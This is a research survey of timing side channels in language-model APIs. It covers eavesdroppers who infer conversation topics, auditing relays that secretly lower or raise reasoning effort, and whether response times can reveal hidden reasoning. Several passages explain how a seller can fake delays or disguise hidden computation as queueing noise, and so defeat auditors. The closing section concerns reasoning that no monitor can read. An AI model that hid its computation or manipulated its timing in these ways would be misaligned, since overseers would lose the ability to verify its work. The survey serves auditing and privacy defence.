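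The researchers measured this using conversations on ten medical topics and ten legal ones, so guessing within either set would be right 10% of the time. Traffic from the GPT-4o API, which grouped tokens, revealed the topic in 73% of the medical cases and 81% of the legal ones. For a chatbot built on the same API, the figures were 92% and 89%. The researchers describe OpenAI's API as unpadded, so they probably made these measurements before OpenAI added padding in August 2025. That change would not have helped the chatbot's users, because the leak arises after the padding is removed.

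### Whether some leakage is unavoidable

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove that some leakage must remain in any system that meets certain conditions. The theorem concerns encrypted traffic in general rather than language models. It measures leakage as mutual information, the number of bits by which observing the traffic reduces uncertainty about what the user is doing.

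In the simplest case, a user is equally likely to be doing either of two things, so an observer begins with one bit of uncertainty. The proof assumes that some feature of the traffic, such as the total number of bytes, differs on average by at least Δ between the two activities before any disguise. It also assumes that padding, delays and the network together alter the traffic by no more than C on average, where K is the most that the feature can change for each unit of alteration. Finally, the observer's measurements must preserve at least a fraction ρ of the difference that remains. The mutual information I then has a lower limit:

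I ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2KC) / 2)²

This holds only if C is smaller than Δ/(2K). The disguise can move each of the two averages by at most KC, so it can bring them closer together by at most 2KC. If that is less than Δ, a gap remains that an observer can learn from. In an example from Liu and colleagues, with ρ = 0.8, Δ = 1 and KC = 0.2, the best classifier would be right at least 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The guaranteed leakage is only about 0.04 bits.

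The argument depends mostly on the condition on C, which is that the provider disguises its traffic only moderately. Liu and colleagues justify this condition by arguing that stronger disguise adds too much overhead. They cite a strong defence for the anonymity network Tor that increases delay by 78% and needs 135% more bandwidth. But a chatbot's text answer contains much less data than a web page or a video, and Carlini and Nasr's estimates suggest that a provider could hide the intervals between tokens with fairly little overhead. Hiding the length of the answer would require further padding, because a long answer would still take longer to send.

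The theorem also guarantees only that leakage is above zero, which may be too little to matter in a single conversation but can matter over many. If the observations are independent, the chance of a wrong guess falls exponentially with their number, so someone who asks about the same illness every week is more exposed than someone who asks once. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should aim for the least leakage achievable within set limits on bandwidth and delay.

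### What an auditor loses

Padding hides size from a network observer but not from the user, who decrypts the answer. OpenAI puts its random characters in a separate field of each message, which the customer's software can ignore. The field is included by default, but customers who trust their network can switch it off to save bandwidth, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a documentation page for one of its programming libraries. Dummy packets need not affect the user either, since the user's software has to discard them to display the answer. Microsoft and Mistral adopted padding similar to OpenAI's, so these fixes protect users from eavesdroppers and barely affect an auditor's timings.

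Grouping or delaying tokens blurs the timing for everyone, because it changes when text leaves the server. The blur is usually small compared with the delay from hidden reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, waiting to fill a group of five delays the first token by about 0.08 seconds, while 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens delay it by 20 seconds. Even a group of 55 tokens, about the size that some Gemini models used, would add only about a second. With either group size, an auditor could still tell whether a service paused for a long time before answering.

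These defenses would hide smaller effects. The late-2025 audit of shared caches relied on an average gap of 0.04 seconds, which grouping could easily hide. Sending tokens at a steady rate could also have hidden the change that Carlini and Nasr noticed in GPT-4, because easy and hard text would have arrived at the same speed. The loss would be most serious for a model with recurrent depth, because fixed intervals would remove the variation in time per token, which is one of the few outward signs of its extra computation.

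The most thorough form of grouping is to send the whole answer at once. Weiss and colleagues list this among their defences, and Microsoft suggests it to users concerned about privacy. The user can then measure only the total time, which covers both the hidden reasoning and the writing of the visible answer. They can still estimate the writing time from the number of visible tokens, but they can no longer see a pause in the middle of the answer.

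In some attacks, the user is the adversary. REST drafts text from a store of earlier conversations, and Wei and colleagues showed that a customer could extract text from that store by observing which tokens arrived together. They recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. To the provider, this customer looks much like an auditor, since both send carefully chosen prompts and study how the answers arrive. Grouping tokens more coarsely would hinder both. But Wei and colleagues also recommend keeping private data out of the store, which affects only the attacker.

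Providers had a similar choice with prompt caching. Separate caches for each organisation stopped strangers from probing one another's prompts but still let customers test their own. The deliberate delays described in *Mirage* would hide caching from strangers and customers alike. Privacy is a good reason to separate customers and pad network traffic, but a weaker reason to hide a service's timing from the person using it, unless that timing exposes somebody else's data.

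Sending tokens at fixed intervals is harder to classify, because it protects users from eavesdroppers but also hides the timing pattern from users. A provider could let customers on trusted networks turn it off, as OpenAI does with padding. An auditor could confirm that padding was off, because the padding field would be missing from the messages. But the messages would not show whether the provider had stopped smoothing the timing, so the auditor would have to trust the provider.

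## The case that timing proves little because the seller controls it

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) is the most direct test of the sceptics' argument that a seller can change its own response times. It examines whether customers who pay for high reasoning effort receive it from relays, the intermediaries between customers and model providers. Its audit method, SWAP, uses only a relay's answers, not its response times or token counts.

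A relay can read each request before forwarding it, so it can change the effort setting. When Zhang and colleagues did this with models from four major providers, the requests went through normally and nothing in the responses revealed the change. A relay can also edit the token counts in a response and delay a finished answer for any length of time. Agreement between the count and the delay may therefore only mean that the relay adjusted them to match.

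Relays' token counts sometimes look wrong. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official APIs. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count, and at least one of them charged for the surplus. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether it had added text to the prompts or only changed the numbers.

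A relay can profit from changing the effort in either direction. If it charges a monthly fee or a fixed price per request, lowering the effort saves money on reasoning tokens. If it resells tokens at a markup, raising the effort sells more of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) leaves effort out of its relay audit on the grounds that changing it brings no extra profit when customers pay by the token. That seems right for lowering the effort, as long as the relay reports its token counts honestly, but not for raising it.

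### Comparing a relay with itself

A single answer shows little about the effort behind it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call reasoning effort a credence good, an economist's term for something whose value buyers cannot judge even after receiving it. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 command-line tasks at two of its highest effort levels. At the higher level, it solved five tasks that it had failed at the lower level but failed eight that it had solved there. They ran each task only once per level, so some of these reversals were probably chance, but customers usually get only one run too. A wrong answer at high effort therefore doesn't prove that the seller supplied less effort than it charged for.

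An auditor could collect many answers and compare them with the official API's, but this is expensive, and some relay customers have no access to that API. Stored reference answers also go out of date. On Zhang and colleagues' test problems, Gemini 3 Flash was 26 percentage points more accurate at high effort than at low effort on 24 October 2026, but 7 points more accurate on 26 November.

SWAP instead compares the relay with itself. The auditor generates a new problem and sends it twice, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower control effort. A coin toss decides which request goes first, and each carries a random identifier to prevent caching. One type of problem asks for a winning first move in Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing stones from heaps. The heaps might hold 8, 21, 33 and 61 stones. A program marks both answers, and the auditor records which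 was better or that they tied. For each model, the auditor sets the difficulty so that low effort starts to produce errors but the paid effort mostly doesn't.

The null hypothesis is that the relay cheats by lowering the paid request to the control effort. The model then receives the same request twice, so each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the chance that the paid answer wins seven times in a row is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. If the relay delivers the paid effort, the paid answer should win more often than it loses.

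An auditor who checks the score after every pair and stops at a favourable moment could mistake a lucky streak for evidence. SWAP avoids this with a method that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, survey, in which evidence takes the form of winnings in a betting game and stays valid whenever the auditor stops. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and always stakes a fraction f of it on the paid answer. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and a tie changes nothing. The best fraction depends on how much the extra effort helps, which the auditor doesn't know, so SWAP spreads the first unit evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1. After s wins and l losses, the total is

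E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)ˢ (1 − f)ˡ df

The auditor certifies the relay when E reaches 20. If the relay is cheating by treating both requests alike, the game is fair and E has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Six straight wins bring E to 18.1 and seven bring it to 31.9, so certification takes at least seven wins, and a single loss raises that to ten. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list two relay audits that ended in certification after six pairs, which these settings do not allow.

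The number of pairs needed rises quickly as the benefit of extra effort shrinks. By the paper's approximation, an honest relay needs about 36 pairs that do not tie if the paid answer wins 70% of them, and about 149 if it wins 60%. The auditor gives up after three times the number expected for an honest relay, with a minimum of 20 pairs. To decide what went wrong, the auditor averages the scores of all the answers. If the average is closer to the model's normal score at low effort, the auditor calls the failure a downgrade. Otherwise, the auditor calls it an upgrade, meaning the relay ran the cheap requests at higher effort.

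The 5% limit applies only to relays that treat the paid request no better than the control. A relay that cut maximum effort to medium would still treat the paid request better than a low-effort control, and could pass. Zhang and colleagues expect that the auditor would usually run out of pairs before such a relay passed, but their controlled test did not include this case. A relay might also recognise SWAP's problems, which come from seven families of puzzles, and answer those honestly while downgrading everything else. Someone who timed a standard set of prompts would have the same problem.

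### A downgrade hidden by a delay

Zhang and colleagues built their own relay to test SWAP against known cheating. It forwarded some requests unchanged and lowered the effort of others. For a third group, it lowered the effort and added enough delay to restore the normal response time. With Gemini 3 Flash, paid requests took 34.1 seconds on the honest service, 7.6 seconds when downgraded, and 31.6 seconds when downgraded and delayed.

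A customer who knew the usual response time would have noticed the plain downgrade immediately but would have had little reason to suspect the delayed one. Adding the delay also takes the relay almost no resources, since it only has to hold a finished answer for 24 seconds. SWAP certified every honest service, 3.7% of those downgraded without a delay, and none of those downgraded with one. The difference between the two downgraded groups is presumably due to chance, since a delay does not change the answers.

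These results cover the 20 of 27 models for which Zhang and colleagues found problems that made an audit affordable. One certification cost between a tenth of a cent and $3.70. For six of the other seven, extra effort changed scores too little. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could solve the hardest problems in every family at low effort. On some harder counting problems, it got two thirds right at both effort levels.

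The seventh, Claude Fable 5.2, showed a difference only on a problem about arranging nine letters under more than ten constraints. At low effort it used about 11,000 tokens and answered incorrectly, and at high effort it used about 22,000 and answered correctly. An audit with such problems would cost more than $10.

Zhang and colleagues argue that downgrading these models does customers correspondingly little harm, at least on tasks that a program can grade. They accept that effort may matter more in writing or analysis, which are hard to score consistently. More important for this report, SWAP detects better answers rather than hidden work. Fable 5.2 did about twice as much reasoning at high effort on that problem, and its response time probably rose accordingly. On models like this, the main outward signs of extra reasoning may be response time and token count, and a relay can fake both.

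### Seven commercial relays

Zhang and colleagues then ran 89 audits on seven commercial relays, labeled A to G. Of these, 69 ended in certification, nine in a finding of downgrade and 11 in a finding of upgrade. Relay A passed with all 20 models, while each of the other six failed with at least one. The table shows four audits of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Relay | Score at paid effort | Score at low effort | Time at paid effort | Time at low effort | Result |
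|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | 9.2 s | 1.3 s | Certified |
| B | 1.00 | 0.11 | 14.3 s | 1.7 s | Certified |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.7 s | 1.8 s | Downgrade |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | 9.6 s | 7.8 s | Upgrade |

Relay A's figures are identical to those of the honest channel that Zhang and colleagues used to calibrate the test for this model, so the two may be the same service. If so, every relay the researchers did not already know to be honest failed at least once.

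Some results are hard to explain innocently. Claude Sonnet 5 normally scored 0.99 at the paid effort and 0.76 at low effort, but on relay G it scored 0.02 and 0.01. Scores that far below the low-effort result suggest either no reasoning at all or a weaker model. With reasoning switched off, Tencent's Hy4 normally solved none of its problems, but on relay B it solved all of them.

Other failures are marginal. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 at the paid effort on both relay F and relay B. At low effort, it scored 0.70 on F and 0.72 on B. Zhang and colleagues classify F as a downgrade and B as an upgrade because their averages fall on either side of the dividing line. Scores on the honest channel were not very different, at 0.95 for the paid effort and 0.67 for low effort, and an honest relay could have produced either result by bad luck.

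A relay may also translate effort settings openly. According to LLM Gateway's documentation page *Reasoning*, the relay sends some Gemini models "high" when a customer asks for a level they do not offer. Inference.net's *Reasoning* explains that a request for no reasoning runs at the default effort on three Claude models, which always reason. An audit that used "none" as the control on those models could record an upgrade even though the relay had disclosed this. Zhang and colleagues do not name the relays, so readers cannot check the results against the relays' own terms. Wu and colleagues say of their own study that a difference from the official service is not in itself a breach of contract.

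### What the relays' response times showed

Three of the nine downgrades took longer than the honest service. On relay F, GPT-6.1 Terra took 29.7 seconds at the effort level the customer had paid for, about twice the usual 14.4, while its score fell from 0.89 to 0.72. A customer who relied on the delay would have thought the model was reasoning more than usual. The relay didn't need to fake the delay, since a queue or a busy server could have caused it.

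Timing is much better evidence if an auditor compares the two requests within each relay, as SWAP does with their scores. Ten of the 20 failed audits involved models that, on the honest channel, took between 3.6 and 12 times as long at the paid effort as at the control effort. In nine of those ten, the relay took about the same time for both requests, with ratios between 0.75 and 1.23, so the times alone would have correctly raised suspicion. In the tenth, Gemini 3 Flash on relay B, the paid request still took three times as long as the control request, possibly because the relay raised low-effort requests only to an intermediate level.

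Timing would have been of little use for the other ten failures, because even on the honest channel those models took at most 1.4 times as long at the paid effort as at low effort. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, took 28.5 seconds at the paid effort and 25.8 at low effort. Zhang and colleagues also publish response times for only two of the 69 successful audits, too few to estimate how often a timing test would wrongly flag an honest relay.

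None of this refutes the sceptics, because the nine relay audits that timing would have flagged show no sign that a relay disguised its response times. All three downgrades among them came from relay C, which returned both answers within four seconds and evidently added no delay to the paid one. If auditors began to rely on response times, relay C could add delay as easily as Zhang and colleagues did.

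Other studies of relays have also found that timing is weak evidence. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured ten relays and treated response time only as a supporting signal. Even on OpenAI's own API, GPT-4o took between 2.7 and 122 seconds on their maths problems, though those figures include failed attempts and retries. One relay's times varied about as much as the official API's, although only 62% of its answers looked like GPT-4o's, compared with 98% on the official API. In *KeyPooling*, Sun and colleagues tried to tell cached from uncached responses in 380 relay measurements and scored 0.518, where guessing scores 0.5. But they had not collected those measurements for a timing test, and caching saves far less time than hidden reasoning takes.

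### Hiding too little work and too much

A seller can add delay to disguise a service that does too little work, but not one that does too much, because the service cannot send an answer before the model has produced it. When relay B ran Hy4 with reasoning supposedly switched off, the response took 21.7 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds on the honest channel.

This makes a fast response more informative than a slow one, because it limits how much hidden reasoning there can have been:

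hidden tokens ≤ response time × fastest possible tokens per second

To calculate the most hidden tokens a model could have generated before responding, an auditor must know the model's fastest possible speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. At that speed, the model could generate 15,000 hidden tokens in 20 seconds. A company that moved a model to faster hardware without announcing it could add a lot of reasoning and keep the response time the same. It could also exceed the auditor's limit by running several copies of the model in parallel.

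Faster service is less useful to a relay. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes an option that runs the same model faster at a premium price. A relay that raised the effort to sell more tokens would have to pay that premium to hide the change.

A seller could also make every response take the same time. If a relay released each answer 30 seconds after the request, an answer that took 22 seconds to produce would look the same as one that took one second. The relay would have to do this before customers learned what a normal response time was, and it would seem slower than its competitors. Random delays are less effective. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a paper on hiding cached responses from other customers, notes that such noise can average out over repeated requests. With 100 independent requests, the random error in the average is a tenth of the error in one. The relay that Zhang and colleagues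 built added a delay meant to match the honest response time, and averaging would not have removed it.

Timing can prove that a machine is doing only the work it should, but only under strict conditions. *SAGE* (2022) describes checking an untrusted graphics processor by making it compute a checksum within a known time. The checksum program has to be the fastest possible version, or an attacker could write a faster one and use the time saved to forge the result. It also has to occupy the whole processor, so nothing else can run alongside it, and take almost the same time on every run. Customers of a commercial language model normally don't know what hardware the company uses, how fast that hardware could run the model, or how much of its capacity is idle.

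### Relays and model developers

A model's developer has more control over response times than a relay does. A relay can only add time to the provider's response, or pay for a faster service if the provider offers one. The developer also chooses the hardware, the batch size and the order of the queue. A customer can check a relay against the developer's own API, but there is no outside standard for what the developer means by "high" effort.

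The developer's motives are different, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell speed as an extra, so slowing their answers down would make their products less attractive. When a developer cuts reasoning, the aim may be to shorten the wait, and adding the time back would defeat that purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case. In March 2026 the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It announced the change in the tool itself. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default in April.

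A developer with flat-rate subscribers still has one of the relay's motives, since it pays for reasoning that brings in no extra revenue. Anthropic mentions that medium effort also made users' allowances last longer. But the same report describes an unintended change, in which a bug in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The deletions also made later requests miss the prompt cache, which would normally slow them down. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The argument that a seller can forge delays does not apply to an accident like this, because the company did not know there was anything to hide.

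## Separating computing time from queues, caches and network delay

The three views differ first on how much of a measured delay comes from the model's own computation. People who treat timing as evidence expect that computation to leave a regular pattern, which an outsider can recover with enough careful measurements. Sceptics expect queues and other conditions on the provider's machines to hide the pattern, or at least to leave any single delay open to several explanations. The privacy argument depends less on the source of the delay, because an eavesdropper can exploit a difference in delay between two topics without knowing what causes it. People who want the leaks closed therefore expect noise to weaken timing attacks without stopping them. Wei and colleagues found roughly this on a simulated busy server, where their timing attack got worse but still did better than guessing.

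### Queues and shared machines

As a server gets busier, waiting times rise slowly at first and then very steeply. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) describes this with a simple queueing formula:

R / T = 1 / (1 − ρ)

In the formula R = T/(1 − ρ), T is the computing time a request needs, R is the response time including the wait, and ρ is utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. A request that needs two seconds of computing therefore takes four seconds at 50% utilisation and 20 seconds at 90%. Real services process many requests together, so the formula shows how response time rises with utilisation better than it predicts actual response times.

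Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured how load affects delay on a machine they controlled. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor and sent it bursts of 8 to 56 simultaneous requests. From the smallest burst to the largest, the wait before processing began rose from about 0.1 to 5.8 seconds, and the time from the start of processing to the first token rose from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds. Most of the extra delay before the first token was therefore queueing.

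Batching also slowed each answer to roughly half speed under the heaviest load, although the machine as a whole produced three times as many tokens per second. Within 45 seconds, the model could generate an answer of about 1,500 tokens in the smallest bursts of requests and about 600 in the largest. Someone who timed a 45-second answer in one of the largest bursts but assumed the speed of the smallest would estimate two and a half times as many tokens as the model had generated.

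Generation speed can also change within one answer. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, an expired Internet-Draft, notes that the gap between tokens varies as other customers' requests join or leave the batch. Renting a dedicated machine reduces this variation. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) compared shared and dedicated versions of a service at Together AI, which hosts open models, and found that response times varied less on the dedicated version. It also cost more, because the company billed for it by the minute.

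### Data centres, networks and caches

The choice of data centre can affect first-token time more than the distance to it. For *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) collected more than 900,000 first-token times for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's cloud. They sent requests from seven regions to six, 40 times every 15 minutes, for three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026. Each prompt had fewer than ten tokens, so prefill took almost no time.

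In Martin and Dogar's measurements, the typical request came back fastest when it stayed within its own region. But for requests sent from London, Northern Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile delay was shortest when they went to another continent. London's typical delay rose during the local daytime, whereas Oregon's did not.

In the second round, Martin and Dogar also measured the time to open a connection, which depends on the network but not on the model. Connection times stayed steady while first-token times jumped, so queueing is the most likely cause. Martin and Dogar could not confirm this because they could not observe the inner workings of Amazon's service.

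Martin and Dogar chose the region for each request, but many customers don't know where their requests go. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that providers may move requests between regions according to availability or price. It also suggests that a provider under heavy load might shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed version of the model, but it did not measure any of these practices. If a provider changed prompts or models in this way, heavy load would affect the computation behind an answer as well as the wait for it, and an auditor could not treat load as background noise.

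Investigators can time the network separately, which makes it easier to allow for in a total delay than in the gaps between tokens. Gaikwad explains that several tokens may arrive in one packet, which produces gaps near zero followed by a longer one, even if the model generated the tokens at a steady pace. Pouryousef and colleagues ran their models themselves but still could not separate token generation time from the effects of serving software and packets in their plot of response timing.

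Cache hits can save seconds on a long prompt. At the speed Epoch AI measured for Claude Sonnet 5, reusing the work on 100,000 tokens could save about 1.3 seconds. Investigators can control caching through the prompts they write. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, put a random string at the start of every prompt to prevent any reuse. Epoch AI instead let the service reuse the same short opening every time.

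Changes to the provider's software are harder to control for. Barazandeh and colleagues also compared different effort settings on Claude Haiku 5.5, but they collected the medium-effort answers about 13 hours after the low-effort ones. They acknowledge that they can't tell an effect of effort from a change at the provider during those hours. Some companies let customers monitor for such changes. Groq's *API Reference*, for example, describes a "system fingerprint" that labels the configuration behind each response. The label helps only if the company updates it whenever it changes something that affects speed.

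### How Epoch AI separated the model's work from the noise

Epoch AI's study is a good test of the disagreement because it tried to infer the type of attention closed models use from their response times, despite all these sources of delay. In the traditional design, full attention, a model relates each token in a prompt to every token before it. Doubling the prompt's length quadruples this part of the work, so a graph of response time against prompt length should curve upwards. Newer designs avoid much of this work, so their graphs should be closer to a straight line.

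Epoch AI had reason to look for a difference because the two companies price long prompts differently. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch AI timed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, using prompts from about 50,000 tokens up to 850,000 for the GPT models and 900,000 for the Claude models.

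Each prompt consisted of the shared opening, a new 16-digit number, a long passage from old books and an instruction to answer with the single word "OK". The new number prevented the service from reusing anything after the opening. Epoch AI switched reasoning off, checked that the responses used no reasoning tokens, and sent the requests one at a time over a single connection. Because the models wrote almost nothing and did no hidden reasoning, prefill took up most of the measured time, at least for the longest prompts.

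The requests went out in blocks. Each block contained one prompt of every length, in shuffled order. If Epoch AI had sent all the short prompts first and the long ones later, a server that grew busier during the session would have made length look more costly than it was. Shuffling spreads such changes across all the lengths. Epoch AI then fitted this equation to each model's times:

latency = α + βx + γx² + block effect

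Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The constant α is the part of the delay that does not depend on length, β gives the linear growth, and γ gives the curvature. The block effect accounts for the whole service running slower or faster in some blocks than in others, and the block effects for each model add up to zero.

The remaining noise needs care because queueing delay can only be positive. A busy server can make a request wait, but an idle one can't make it wait for less than no time. Some responses therefore arrive far later than normal, while none arrive correspondingly early, and an ordinary average drifts upwards. Epoch AI dealt with this in three ways:

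- The main fit, Student-t regression, expects occasional extreme values and so gives very slow responses little influence on the curve.
- Stochastic-frontier regression splits the noise into ordinary error, which can go either way, and an extra delay that is never negative. Every request gets some extra delay, though it may be tiny.
- The spike-plus-contention model adds the extra delay to only some of the requests and estimates what share of them it affected.

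For GPT-5.6 Terra, the main fit gave α = 0.65, β = 5.54 and γ = 8.03. In an average block, a prompt of 500,000 tokens (x = 0.5) should therefore take

0.65 + 5.54 × 0.5 + 8.03 × 0.5² ≈ 0.65 + 2.77 + 2.01 ≈ 5.4 seconds

The curved term contributes about two of those seconds. At 850,000 tokens, it contributes 5.8 seconds out of 11.2.

### What the curves showed

The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of γ for each model, with a 95% interval from a related fit that also limits the influence of outliers. Epoch AI later added GPT-6 Astra, a newer model.

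| Model | Estimated γ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

The GPT models' response times clearly curve upwards as prompts get longer. For Terra and Sol, the curve appears under all three treatments of the noise, so a few unusually long waits probably didn't create it. A straight line also fits these two models badly, because it implies a negative delay for very short prompts, which is impossible. Sonnet 5's response times grew almost in a straight line.

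Epoch AI describes Opus 5 in its main text as close to linear, like Sonnet 5, but calls the result inconclusive in its appendix. The appendix's reading is better supported, because the interval for Opus 5 includes both zero, which would mean no curvature, and 8.0, the estimate for Terra. The measurements therefore can't show whether Opus 5 resembles Sonnet 5 or Terra. Its timings were about five times as noisy as Sonnet 5's, and Epoch AI made only 48 requests to it, compared with 112 to Sonnet 5.

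Epoch AI also detected a change between two versions of one model. GPT-6 Sol behaved much like GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol was slower at 50,000 tokens (2.3 seconds instead of 1.3) and faster at 850,000 (15.1 seconds instead of 17.4). Its curvature was 59% lower. A customer who tested only one of these lengths would have wrongly concluded that the new version was slower or faster overall.

The cause of these differences is less certain than the curves themselves. Epoch AI attributes the contrast between the two companies to their models' designs, which is plausible because several open models have adopted designs with less full attention. But shuffling removes only delays unrelated to prompt length. If long prompts wait longer for a free machine, or if a provider sends them to different hardware, the extra time becomes part of β or γ, and none of the three treatments removes it.

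The shared opening made the Claude models' response times much steadier, but it was too short for the saving in prefill to explain the improvement. Epoch AI guessed that requests with a shared opening went to the same data centre or machine, but could not confirm this. Cerebras' *Chat Completions* describes how the company routes requests together if the customer labels them with the same cache key. This makes the guess more plausible but does not show that Anthropic does the same.

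Krupp and colleagues found a similarly regular pattern in the API of Mistral, a French AI company. They sent prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and cut off the answers at four fixed lengths, repeating each combination 80 times. They pinged the server every second and subtracted the ping time to correct for network delay. After they removed outliers, an equation much like Epoch AI's accounted for 98.8% of the variation in response time. Each output token took 6.7 milliseconds plus an amount that grew with the length of the prompt, for a total of about 9.2 milliseconds with a 200,000-token prompt. An estimate of hidden reasoning that ignored this increase would be too high for long prompts.

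Krupp and colleagues then looked for the API's timing pattern on their own machines, running the model in 15 configurations. The closest match was a pair of processors handling one request at a time. Mistral is unlikely to serve its customers that way, and the match was loose, with predictions that typically differed by 1.9 seconds. They warn that different hardware can produce similar timings. Although they had measured the API's average behaviour well, they could not tell what equipment produced it.

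### From an average to one slow answer

Both studies support using timing as evidence, but only for properties that show up across many requests. More measurements make the curve more certain but don't reduce the scatter in individual response times.

Suppose that Opus 5, with reasoning switched off, answers three seconds later than the fitted curve predicts. At 50 tokens a second, that is enough time for 150 hidden tokens. But according to Epoch AI's main fit, about 6% of ordinary requests to Opus 5 would be at least that late without any hidden reasoning. For Terra, the same delay would occur about once in 10,000 requests, so it would be a much better reason for suspicion. However, 72 requests are far too few to check such a small probability, and even a delay that rare would show only that something unusual had happened, not that the model had reasoned.

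Hidden work can also look exactly like the noise that these methods remove because, like queueing, it only adds time. If a service secretly reasoned before one answer in twenty, the spike-plus-contention model would fit the results well, with the reasoning time included as contention. Krupp and colleagues discarded unusually slow responses, which is sensible for estimating how long a request normally takes, but an auditor who did the same might discard the evidence of hidden reasoning.

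If a service did a fixed amount of hidden work before every answer, the extra time would add to α. Epoch AI's α for GPT-6 Astra is 1.5 seconds, more than twice the value for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer queues, slower routing and a brief hidden step would all raise α, and the measurements can't distinguish them. Epoch AI could study prompt length because it chose and shuffled the lengths, much as the Stanford auditors chose which prompts the service had already seen, but outsiders rarely have that control over hidden reasoning.

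### Processing times reported by providers

A provider could partly separate computing time from other delays by reporting how long each request waited and how long the model worked on it. *Per-Request Metrics*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, describes an option to return the queue time, the time to first token and the generation time with every response. The operator has to switch this option on, and according to the documentation it can noticeably increase the load on a busy server, so a company may have an innocent reason to leave it off.

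Cerebras and Groq return separate times for queueing, processing the prompt and generating the answer. In Groq's sample response, a request waited 0.037 seconds in the queue, and the model then took 0.0007 seconds to process the prompt and 0.463 seconds to generate 556 tokens. Fireworks AI's *Performance Metrics Overview* describes a time to first token that is measured on the company's server and so excludes delay on the customer's network.

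Two larger model developers document less. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists a single processing time for each request, without dividing it into stages or stating whether it includes time in the queue. Using this figure instead of the measured delay would exclude some or all of the network time, but would not rule out the other explanations. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* explains that the server may send signals to keep the connection open while a customer waits, and that it closes the connection if the model has not started work after ten minutes. It mentions no reported queue time, so a customer could wait several minutes without learning how much of that was queueing.

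Companies define timing figures differently, so even accurate ones need careful reading. Groq's sample "total time" is the sum of prompt and generation time and excludes queue time, while Cerebras defines its total as the time from submission to completion. NVIDIA's *Per-Request Metrics (Experimental)* describes the same problem within one product, which can run on either of two programs. One program reports queue time separately and the other includes it in generation time, so the same request can produce different figures.

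Such a breakdown would separate queueing from generation for a single answer, which repeated measurement can't do. In the earlier example of a 20-second wait, if the provider reported 5 seconds in the queue and 15 seconds of generation before the visible answer began, queueing alone could not explain the delay. At 50 tokens a second, the 15 seconds would correspond to about 750 hidden tokens, which the user could compare with the reasoning-token count. However, none of the breakdowns described here lists tool calls separately, so a pause for a web search might appear under another heading or not at all.

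The user would still have to trust how the provider divides the delay. They can check that the reported times don't add up to more than the delay they measured, but a provider could label generation time as queueing without changing the total. The relay audit by Zhang and colleagues avoids seller-supplied figures for this reason. A reported queue time can explain a suspiciously slow answer to a user who trusts the provider, but it is much less useful to one who doubts the reasoning-token count, because the same company supplies both figures.

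## Whether timing can show reasoning that the user does not see

Researchers who measure what models can do without written reasoning need to know whether a model reasoned before it answered, because a few hundred hidden tokens would spoil the measurement. They would have good reason to use response times if those could settle the question, but in 2026 they relied mainly on the provider's reasoning-token count.

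The count covers written reasoning but not extra computation inside the network. The evidence about the two is so different that answering the question for one does little to answer it for the other.

### Models that answer without writing anything first

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested how much a model could work out without leaving text for a monitor to read. They gave 43 sets of questions to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and calculated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for a task that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

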